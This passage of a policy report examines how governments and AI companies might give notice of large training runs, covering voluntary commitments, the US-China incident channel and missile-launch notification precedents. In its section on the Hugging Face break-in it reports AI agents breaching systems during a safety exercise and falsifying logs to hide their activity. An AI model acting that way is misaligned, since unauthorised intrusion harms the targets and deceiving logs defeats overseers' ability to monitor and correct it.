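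Several of the items in a notice can be checked against one another. Belfield points out that training time, FLOP, dataset size and expected capability should be roughly in proportion, so a mismatch would prompt questions. Suppose a company declares a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that will occupy 100,000 H100 chips for 100 days. At their rated speed, those chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. Using less than 2% of that capacity would be very odd, and an official would ask what else the chips were doing. A rival that received only a FLOP range and a rough date could not do this calculation, so less detailed notices are harder to verify.

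Belfield thinks competition law should not be an obstacle if the company publishes the information or gives it to a government, but could be one if a few competitors exchange it privately.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and this was the easiest promise to check. A framework explains how a company will measure severe risks and what it will do if they become intolerable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve published policies among the twenty companies that had joined by then. In late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published no framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness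 in China* (2025) counts eight companies that did not keep the promise, including all three Chinese companies.

The record is better among the companies that train the largest models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all published frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, so the deadline may have had some effect. Some would have appeared without it, since the first companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023. For a notification regime between the United States and China, the missing Chinese frameworks are the more worrying result. Chinese companies joined the scheme without their government, and none of them published a framework, which was the one step that outsiders could check.

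Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers think may be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

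Some companies broke clear promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. The AI newsletter Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* contrasts this with Google's pledges in Seoul and an earlier one to the White House, and notes that OpenAI had also launched its Deep Research tool without such a report. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, similarly concluded that companies had fallen short of the Seoul promises. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let the British government's AI institute test models before release, but three of them had not provided access by late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

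These failures became public because anyone can look for a safety report when a company releases a famous model. Nobody outside the company would notice a missing confidential notice to a home government, because they would not know when one was due. Voluntary notice of training runs would probably have a worse record than voluntary safety reports, unless someone could detect the runs independently.

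### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has a more regular system. It began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and drew up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, has published reports on how developers apply the code. Companies and other organisations, not states, submit these reports voluntarily.

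Company reports under the Hiroshima AI Process cover governance, security and risk management. Only 25 companies published one in the first year, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version of the reporting framework, with more multiple-choice answers and separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that use them. IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) reports that more than 50 companies have pledged to complete it.

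Companies can submit a report at any time and are invited to update it once a year. An annual update suits a description of how a company works, but a 100-day run could start and finish between two updates. Companies are not asked to give notice of individual runs, and there is no sign that any has announced one through the framework. The 2026 changes are meant to attract small companies and those that only use AI, so they will add many reports from organisations that could never afford a frontier run.

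The framework could still carry notices of training runs if the G7 wanted it to. Companies already send information to its website, where anyone in the world can read it. The OECD would need to add a short form for companies to complete before a large run, with rough dates and a FLOP range. American developers would probably object to notices that the Chinese government could read.

### The White House Accord

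President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. (Trump had just ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the Seoul commitments, but Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

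Under the accord, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) both during training and after release. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control: the company sets up the monitoring, an internal team checks it, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Information about a training run therefore reaches the company's directors, but the accord does not require the company to tell the US government or any foreign government anything. No company is known to have announced a training run through the accord.

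The five best-resourced developers all signed the accord, so its coverage is excellent, but its terms are weak. It has no penalties, and it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding". The text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If Congress did so, it could require the auditors to report large runs to the government, which would restore much of what the United States lost when Order 14110 was revoked. Chinese companies have no part in the accord, so Beijing would have no reason to treat it as a concession to match.

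### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants an agreement among governments. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of the world's major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Britain aims to have leaders agree to it at their summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

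10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The statement does not mention notification of training runs. No state has signed anything yet, so no company could have announced a run through the Manchester Compact.

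The second guardrail is the natural place for such a notice. In September Burnham had said that global principles should provide the transparency and access needed to improve preparedness, according to Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*. A government can prepare better for a model if it learns of the training months before the release. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards cover only finished models and incidents, adding training runs during the negotiations will be harder.

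Incident reports alone would give governments much less warning. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during security tests in May 2026. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, the testing firm told the developers in late July. Google notified the authorities and the affected companies, but it did not confirm the breaches publicly until September, about four months after they happened.

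The G20 has the right members. It includes both frontier states, as well as France and Saudi Arabia, the other two countries in Epoch AI's mid-2025 count. But the group works by consensus, and President Trump has dismissed the idea, writing in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Under its American presidency in 2026, the G20 has concentrated on growth, for instance in G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026). Britain may therefore have to choose between a text that every member can sign but that does not mention training runs, and a stronger one that the United States would not sign.

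### The China-led and US-led groupings

China and the United States have each built a group. China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. The Asian members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan.

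The World AI Cooperation Organization is an intergovernmental body with a permanent seat in Shanghai, so it could in principle receive and circulate notices. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of the agreement, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), mentions no duty to disclose training runs. At the launch, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to the Center for American Progress, but his remarks on openness drew the most attention, and many took them to refer to China's freely downloadable models.

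Pax Silica, which the United States launched in 2025, deals with the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. By June 2026 it had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed its statement on AI opportunity, according to IANS's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names the United Kingdom, the European Union, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the members. It also quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, as saying that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

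A duty to notify would fit badly with that aim, and none of the published commitments includes one. In November the United States and nine other members signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. It provides for five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI, according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). That group could discuss large training runs, though most of the runs it discussed would be American.

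Each grouping includes only one of the two frontier states. If both groupings introduced notification, Indonesia might learn of Chinese runs and Japan of American ones, but the United States and China would still not notify each other. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both groupings, would receive both sets of notices. Such notices could still be useful to members, but they would not reduce the danger that one frontier state misjudges what the other is doing.

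### What states without frontier developers gain

Public disclosure gives states with no frontier developer some information without requiring anything in return. A ministry in Nairobi can read a company's safety framework or Hiroshima report as easily as the White House can. It learns how the company tests for dangerous abilities, but not when a much stronger model will be ready. Belfield argues that dates and expected capabilities would help governments prepare their cyber defences, police, schools and retraining services. A state that imports all its AI needs time to prepare as much as one that produces it. Yet the Seoul commitments reserve confidential details for home governments and other trusted actors, so a state with no frontier developer depends on a company or a friendly government to share them.

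These states can gain more from shared expertise. The International AI Safety Report (2026), whose advisory panel has nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, offers a common assessment of the risks that a government can use without a laboratory of its own. Britain has also offered other countries help from its AI Security Institute.

Joining a group of states can bring material benefits too. When the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica, a minister said the country would gain faster approval for investments in the United States and access to technology that many countries lack, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026). The Emirates did not have to promise information about training runs in return, although two of the Seoul signatories are based there.

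Many governments would struggle to use a notice of a large training run. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* compares 135 countries and finds evidence of implementation for only 55% of active AI policy frameworks, and 45% of those in the Global South. A health ministry told about a model with possible biological risks would need someone who could explain what to do before the model arrived. For such a state, an offer of expert help may be more useful than being notified.

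## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two frontier states, agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI risks. Neither government has to tell the other about a training run. But if they ever agree to announce planned runs, the notices would most likely start in this channel.

### The Geneva talks and the Beijing summit

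The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap.

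The delegations were also badly matched. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame this mismatch for the drift into politics and trade. Beijing also treated the talks largely as a way to steady the overall relationship, much like earlier climate talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Better-matched delegations could prevent that drift into politics and trade but would do little about the suspicion that Sullivan describes.

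In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed when President Trump took office. Sullivan says that he urged the incoming officials to continue the dialogue, but that they did not seem very interested.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that they had agreed to a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected talks on keeping powerful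 models away from non-state actors to begin within four to eight weeks, but they did not begin until September.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident showed what an emergency channel might be for. On 21 July OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for researchers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was "even more capable" (Sherman 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took part in the break-in during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by the US government broadcaster VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal.

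Hugging Face noticed the break-in about a week earlier but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI's announcement. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* points out how easily states could misread such an incident. It quotes Stella Biderman, who runs the AI nonprofit EleutherAI, as saying that people would have considered the same attack by a Chinese model an act of cyberwarfare.

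A government in that position has a strong reason to admit quickly that the attack was an accident, because doing so may prevent retaliation. Advance notice of the training run would have helped much less. Even if Hugging Face had known that OpenAI was training a powerful model, it could not have worked out from this who was inside its systems.

### The September agreement

Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security when he met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent argued for more transparency between the world's first and second AI powers, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The American side left out chip export controls, which had derailed the Geneva talks. China did not endorse the idea at the time. Xinhua called the talks "frank, in-depth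 and constructive" but announced no agreement on a mechanism, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*.

The two sides had a deal five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. Their published texts are short and nearly identical in substance.

| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
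| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American wording but keeps its own |

The difference in terminology is probably harmless, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. It would become a problem if either side later argued that an ordinary AI agent was not intelligent enough to be covered. Neither text mentions training runs or obliges a government to use the channel.

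The governments disagree more about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an important pathway to AI that benefits everyone and said the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These positions are compatible as long as the channel carries only warnings between the two governments, but they would conflict over whether to copy notices to an international body.

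### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent said on 10 November that the next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

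The next day Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included that agreement. A private understanding between two presidents may still influence their governments, but other states can't read it, and a successor can easily deny that it existed.

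As of early December, there was no public sign that the incident channel had begun operating. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

### What the agreement leaves undefined

The published texts do not define an incident, name the offices at each end of the channel, or specify how quickly one government must warn the other. It is also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

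How often the two countries notify each other would depend heavily on what triggers a notice. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's trigger but would probably fall short of the harm Chan described. A low threshold would produce many notices and expose each country's companies to embarrassment, while a high one might leave the channel unused for years.

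Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, since a diplomat on night duty can't judge whether a strange log file indicates an attack or a malfunction. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The two governments would therefore need a rule for when technical staff must alert a minister, even at night.

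#### What companies must report at home

Each government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of. Triolo argues that both would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents.

China already has some of the necessary rules. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator, oversees this system. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could train a very large model for its own use without filing anything under them. Companies that do offer a public service file around launch, long after training has begun.

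Separate Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. Most network operators must report serious incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one. A Chinese operator would have to report it if an AI agent crippled its network, but it is much less clear that a Chinese developer would have to report it if its own agent broke into a computer abroad. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so officials at least have a category for them.

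American reports would arrive more slowly because the California and New York laws allow days for reporting, compared with hours under the Chinese rules, and the reports go to state offices. The federal government could therefore receive a Chinese notice on the day of an incident while still waiting to hear about a similar one in the United States.

### A voluntary design

The most detailed public plan for such a channel, Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, appeared between the Beijing and Washington summits. It sets out provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This definition excludes slow problems, such as a model's gradual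 loss of accuracy, and would also exclude a planned training run of any size.

The proposed channel would include only the United States and China, because they lead the field and a small group is easier to coordinate. It would carry technical facts about shared dangers, such as a model that is out of control or has been stolen by criminals. Accusations that one government attacked the other, intelligence, and arguments about AI policy would go elsewhere. These categories may be hard to tell apart in the first hours of a crisis, when nobody knows whether a state is behind an attack. A two-country channel also would not have helped Australia when an American AI agent breached its health portal.

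Civilian offices would run both ends of the channel. Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, with technical help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Chinese foreign ministry, with help from the Cyberspace Administration of China. They think military offices are more likely to stop talking when relations sour. The existing defence line is also slow, because callers must arrange a conversation 48 hours ahead. The two offices would exchange messages regularly between emergencies so that staff knew each other and the procedures. With a regular schedule, a missed message would also be a warning.

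#### Why the design avoids enforceable duties

Karson and Koh would make every notification voluntary. They mainly worry that China might demand concessions in return for joining, as it has with earlier bilateral mechanisms. A channel without enforceable duties or one-sided advantages gives Beijing less to bargain over. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel in roughly equal danger, so that neither thinks it is doing the other a favour. Such a channel is also inexpensive, and they would rather start it than wait for either country to develop good domestic reporting.

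MacCarthy and Schonander go further and argue that each side should share its testing methods and adopt whatever it finds useful, without negotiating or making its own precautions depend on the other's. They point to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each government already thought that human control was a good idea, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it.

This reasoning works for incidents because a warning often benefits the sender, but it is weaker when staying silent is safer. A company whose model has copied files from a foreign ministry may hope that nobody notices, and its government may share that hope. Without a duty to notify, the other country could not accuse that government of breaking a promise. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the dialogue to aim for modest constraints on both countries' AI, but such constraints would give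 Beijing the bargaining power that Karson and Koh want to avoid.

### The record of unanswered calls

The United States and China have had crisis lines for decades, but these have failed in several of the crises when they were most needed.

| Crisis | Line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Beijing–Washington hotline | Calls went unanswered |
| Collision of an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan, 2001 | Beijing–Washington hotline | Calls went unanswered |
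| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Defense Telephone Link | China left the line dormant |
| Chinese balloon over the United States, 2023 | Defense Telephone Link | The Chinese military did not connect the US defence secretary's call |

Accounts differ on whether China suspended the defence line in 2022. Karson and Koh write that it never formally did, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing suspended the line that August and agreed to restore it in November 2023. Whether the suspension was formal mattered little in practice, because an American official who called during the balloon crisis got no answer. Contacts since November 2023 have been limited.

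China has cut off contact to show displeasure. It might keep talking through a technical office if the incident were plainly an accident that frightened both sides. But the collision near Hainan was also an accident, and it quickly turned into a dispute over blame. An American AI agent that shut down a Chinese port could lead to a similar dispute.

The two militaries are trying to improve their own lines of communication. The presidents agreed in September to complete a memorandum on crisis communication, and a joint working group met in Washington on 2–3 November. The Pentagon gave no details of specific agreements. Regular contact in quiet months would be better evidence than another signed agreement that the AI channel will last.

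### What experienced negotiators think is feasible

Before the September summit, Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, asked 13 experts what the new dialogue could achieve. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogues between experts from the two countries. Each expert rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 on both the chance of meaningful progress and importance in reducing serious risks.

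Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about what was possible. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and importance, notice of training runs was not among the leading topics, which were chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

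The sample is very small, and Kimmel found most of the participants through professional contacts. If one former official had changed a rating by one point, that group's average would have moved by 0.14. The exact order of the topics therefore means little. The officials' pessimism deserves more weight because they had seen real talks fail, though they may underestimate how far Mythos and the summer's break-ins have changed the mood. Their group included no Chinese officials, so the survey can't show what Beijing thinks is feasible.

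Kimmel concludes that treaties are unlikely in the near term and recommends direct conversations about incidents that each government has observed. He cites as a warning the 2015 promise by both governments not to support commercial cybertheft intended to benefit their companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the promise did not last. The number and date in a notice of a training run are at least easier to check than a motive.

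### Both governments' objections to limits

Trump has repeatedly said that slowing AI development would help China catch up. Just before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen, he opposed any "globalist regulation" that might stifle the technology. The promise of joint guardrails a day after that meeting was a clear change of tone, but he also told reporters that whoever wins in superintelligence wins.

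China's official language is more welcoming, but Beijing objects to limits that would preserve the American lead. Kimmel cites a recent article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The United States issued new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which must have strengthened that view. Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told Global Times (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026) that Washington seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

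That is a fair description of American policy, and China has resisted similar terms before. Its standard objection to three-way nuclear arms talks is that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Kimmel thinks China is racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating from a weaker position, and sees this as the closest parallel to AI.

Notifying the other government of a training run does not limit development, so neither government's stated objection applies directly. Both might still suspect that notification would lead to limits. American officials could fear a first step towards global governance, and Chinese officials could fear that Washington would use the notices as an inventory for choosing which chips to cut off next.

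### From incidents to planned runs

Incident notices will sometimes reveal training activity, even unintentionally. When OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in, it also disclosed that it had a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A government that received such a notice would ask what the model was, when its training had ended and whether another was on the way. Answering those questions regularly could gradually lead states to announce their training runs. The prospect of such questions could also make a government reluctant to report an incident involving a secret model.

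A state gains less from announcing a planned training run than from reporting an AI incident. It reports an incident to avoid being blamed for an attack. Missile launch notices, which the United States and the Soviet Union adopted late in the Cold War, serve a similar purpose, because the other side might detect a launch and mistake it for an attack. Other states are unlikely to mistake a running data centre for one, so a state that announced a training run would mostly be giving away information in the hope of getting some back.

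#### What each side would reveal

An American notice would reveal little new about hardware, since outsiders already know of many of the largest sites. It would mainly reveal when a stronger model was coming and roughly how large the run was. Chinese companies could use this information to time their own releases and prepare to copy the model through distillation. In April, the White House accused Chinese actors of distillation on an industrial scale.

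China would reveal more about its chips. Suppose it announced a run of 10²⁷ FLOP that would last 100 days. If the chips worked at a third of their rated speed, the run would need about 175,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the current capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. American officials would then know that China had far more computing power available for one run than its best-known site can supply, and would ask how many of the chips were smuggled. A notice that gave only a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP would hide this, because the run could need anywhere from 17,500 to 175,000 H100-equivalents. It would also reassure American officials much less about the scale of China's programme.

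#### Why the leader and the follower value notice differently

The less capable state needs warning of what the leading state is about to build. When Anthropic shared its Mythos model with selected organisations so that they could fix their software, it included no Chinese institutions, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A few months' notice that such a model was in training would have helped Chinese banks and ministries prepare, even without access to it.

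As the leader, the United States has less to learn from an honest notice of a smaller run. It mainly wants assurance that it hasn't missed a large Chinese programme. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times that people in Silicon Valley wonder whether China's focus on practical applications hides a programme "in the mountains somewhere". A voluntary notice can't settle that question, because a government with a secret programme would not announce it. Washington would therefore want verification in return for its own notices. Beijing has more to hide about its chips, so it would find verification the hardest part of the deal to accept.

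The gap also affects each side's willingness to talk. Chan told The Straits Times, in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions. If China nearly caught up, it would have less reason to hide weakness, but Washington might lose the confidence that made talks possible, so the best time for an exchange of notices could be brief.

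An easier first addition to the channel would be a warning that a model with serious cyber capabilities is about to be released. Bessent's planned exchange on pre-release testing is already close to this subject. The warning would omit the size of the training run and the chips used, which China most wants to protect, and would reveal less of an American developer's schedule than a notice before training. Like the American pre-release tests, it would come late and would not cover models kept internal.

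## Missile launch notices: a bilateral duty and a voluntary code

Since 1988 the United States and Russia have had a legal duty to warn each other before they launch a long-range ballistic missile. Since 2002 a much larger group of states has promised similar warnings under the voluntary Hague Code of Conduct. The United States and Russia belong to both arrangements, but China belongs to neither. Their history shows how binding and voluntary rules can cover the same activity while a major power stays outside both.

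### The 1988 agreement

An officer who sees a missile rise on an early-warning screen has only minutes to judge whether it is a test or an attack. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches that would go beyond their own territory toward the other country. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces how this duty grew. SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty, would have extended it but never entered into force. Negotiators later put launch notices into the draft of START, a much larger treaty on cutting nuclear arsenals.

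In May 1988, START was still three years from signature, but the United States and the Soviet Union had proposed very similar wording on launch notices. According to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the United States therefore suggested in mid-May that they make this provision a separate agreement. They signed it on 31 May.

The *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988; text kept by the Federation of American Scientists) has six short articles. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice before launching any land-based intercontinental ballistic missile or any submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice states the planned date, launch area and impact area. It remains valid for four days, and the sender doesn't need to send another message to postpone the launch within that time or to cancel it.

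The notice does not give the missile's type, its payload or the purpose of the test. For a launch from a submarine, the sender can name just a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which in the Pacific is about 40 million square kilometres. The sender also decides how large an impact area to declare. START, which the two countries signed in 1991, added the missile's type and access to the measurements it broadcasts in flight, but those terms lapsed in December 2009. The 1988 duty has no end date, and either government must give 12 months' written notice to leave.

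### The centres that carry the notices

The notices travel between two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the countries agreed to set up in September 1987. Each government runs the centre in its own capital and staffs it with translators and experts, none of them from the other side. The centres exchange messages, not raw data. The founding agreement lets the parties change the list of notices by mutual consent. The centres eventually carried most of the two countries' arms control notices, so the countries did not have to set up another channel each time they agreed to a new notification duty.

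A more ambitious plan failed. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an attack by American submarine missiles, and three years later Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to share early-warning information. A memorandum of June 2000 provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work around the clock to exchange data on their own countries' launches and those of other countries. A second memorandum, in December, would have extended notices to any ballistic missile that flew farther and rose higher than 500 kilometres, and would have required a report within 48 hours after each launch.

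The Moscow centre never opened. The new Bush administration cared more about missile defence, and the two sides argued over funding, liability and tax. Russia refused to carry out the December memorandum while the United States was building missile defences with its NATO allies in Europe. Notices under the 1988 agreement continued throughout. Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow agreements that address a real security worry tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. But their sample is small, and a narrow agreement may last partly because it requires so little that nobody gains by leaving.

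### The Hague Code of Conduct

The 2002 Code grew out of an export-control group of states that make missiles. Critics saw that group as a cartel protecting a Western lead, so its members opened the Code to every state. The Code is still the only global instrument on ballistic missiles that can carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United Nations disarmament office notes that no treaty limits the spread or use of missiles (UNODA, 2026).

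Under the Code's text, in the Foundation for Strategic Research's *Key documents about the HCoC* (2021), members should give notice before each launch of a ballistic missile or space rocket, stating its general class, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction. Once a year they should also outline their missile and space-launch policies and report how many of each class they launched. Other members can compare the annual totals with the notices they received. Members upload the notices and annual reports to a website run by Austria that only members can read.

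These commitments are political, not legal. The Code sets no deadline for a launch notice and does not firmly define which missiles it covers. Members decide everything by consensus, and despite many proposals they have never widened the notices, for instance to include cruise missiles.

The Code began with 93 members and now has 145, according to the Foundation for Strategic Research's *HCOC Newsletter* (2026). The foundation runs an EU-funded project to promote the Code. In 2024, 172 states voted for a United Nations resolution supporting the Code, so at least 27 of them had not joined it. Only 74 delegations registered for the members' meeting in May 2026.

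Most members have no long-range missile launches to announce. The German Foreign Office's *List of HCoC Subscribing States* (2016) includes Andorra, the Cook Islands and Cape Verde. On a rough count, five of the 145 members have intercontinental missiles or long-range submarine missiles: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and India. Some of the others have shorter-range missiles, and some, such as Japan, launch space rockets. India joined in 2016, while the other four were members from the beginning. The other 51 states to join later spread the norm but added no notices of the launches most likely to look like a nuclear attack.

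### How well members have complied

Maitre and Meyzonnade (2022), in *The HCoC at Twenty*, report that only about a third of members submitted an annual declaration in 2005. The share rose above two thirds within a few years, after a simplified form became available to states with little to declare. Much of the improvement therefore came from states without missiles. Maitre and Meyzonnade call the record of states that do have missiles or space rockets perfectly satisfactory, while Alberque and colleagues call compliance spotty. No public source compares the number of notices with the number of launches, so nobody outside the membership can resolve the disagreement.

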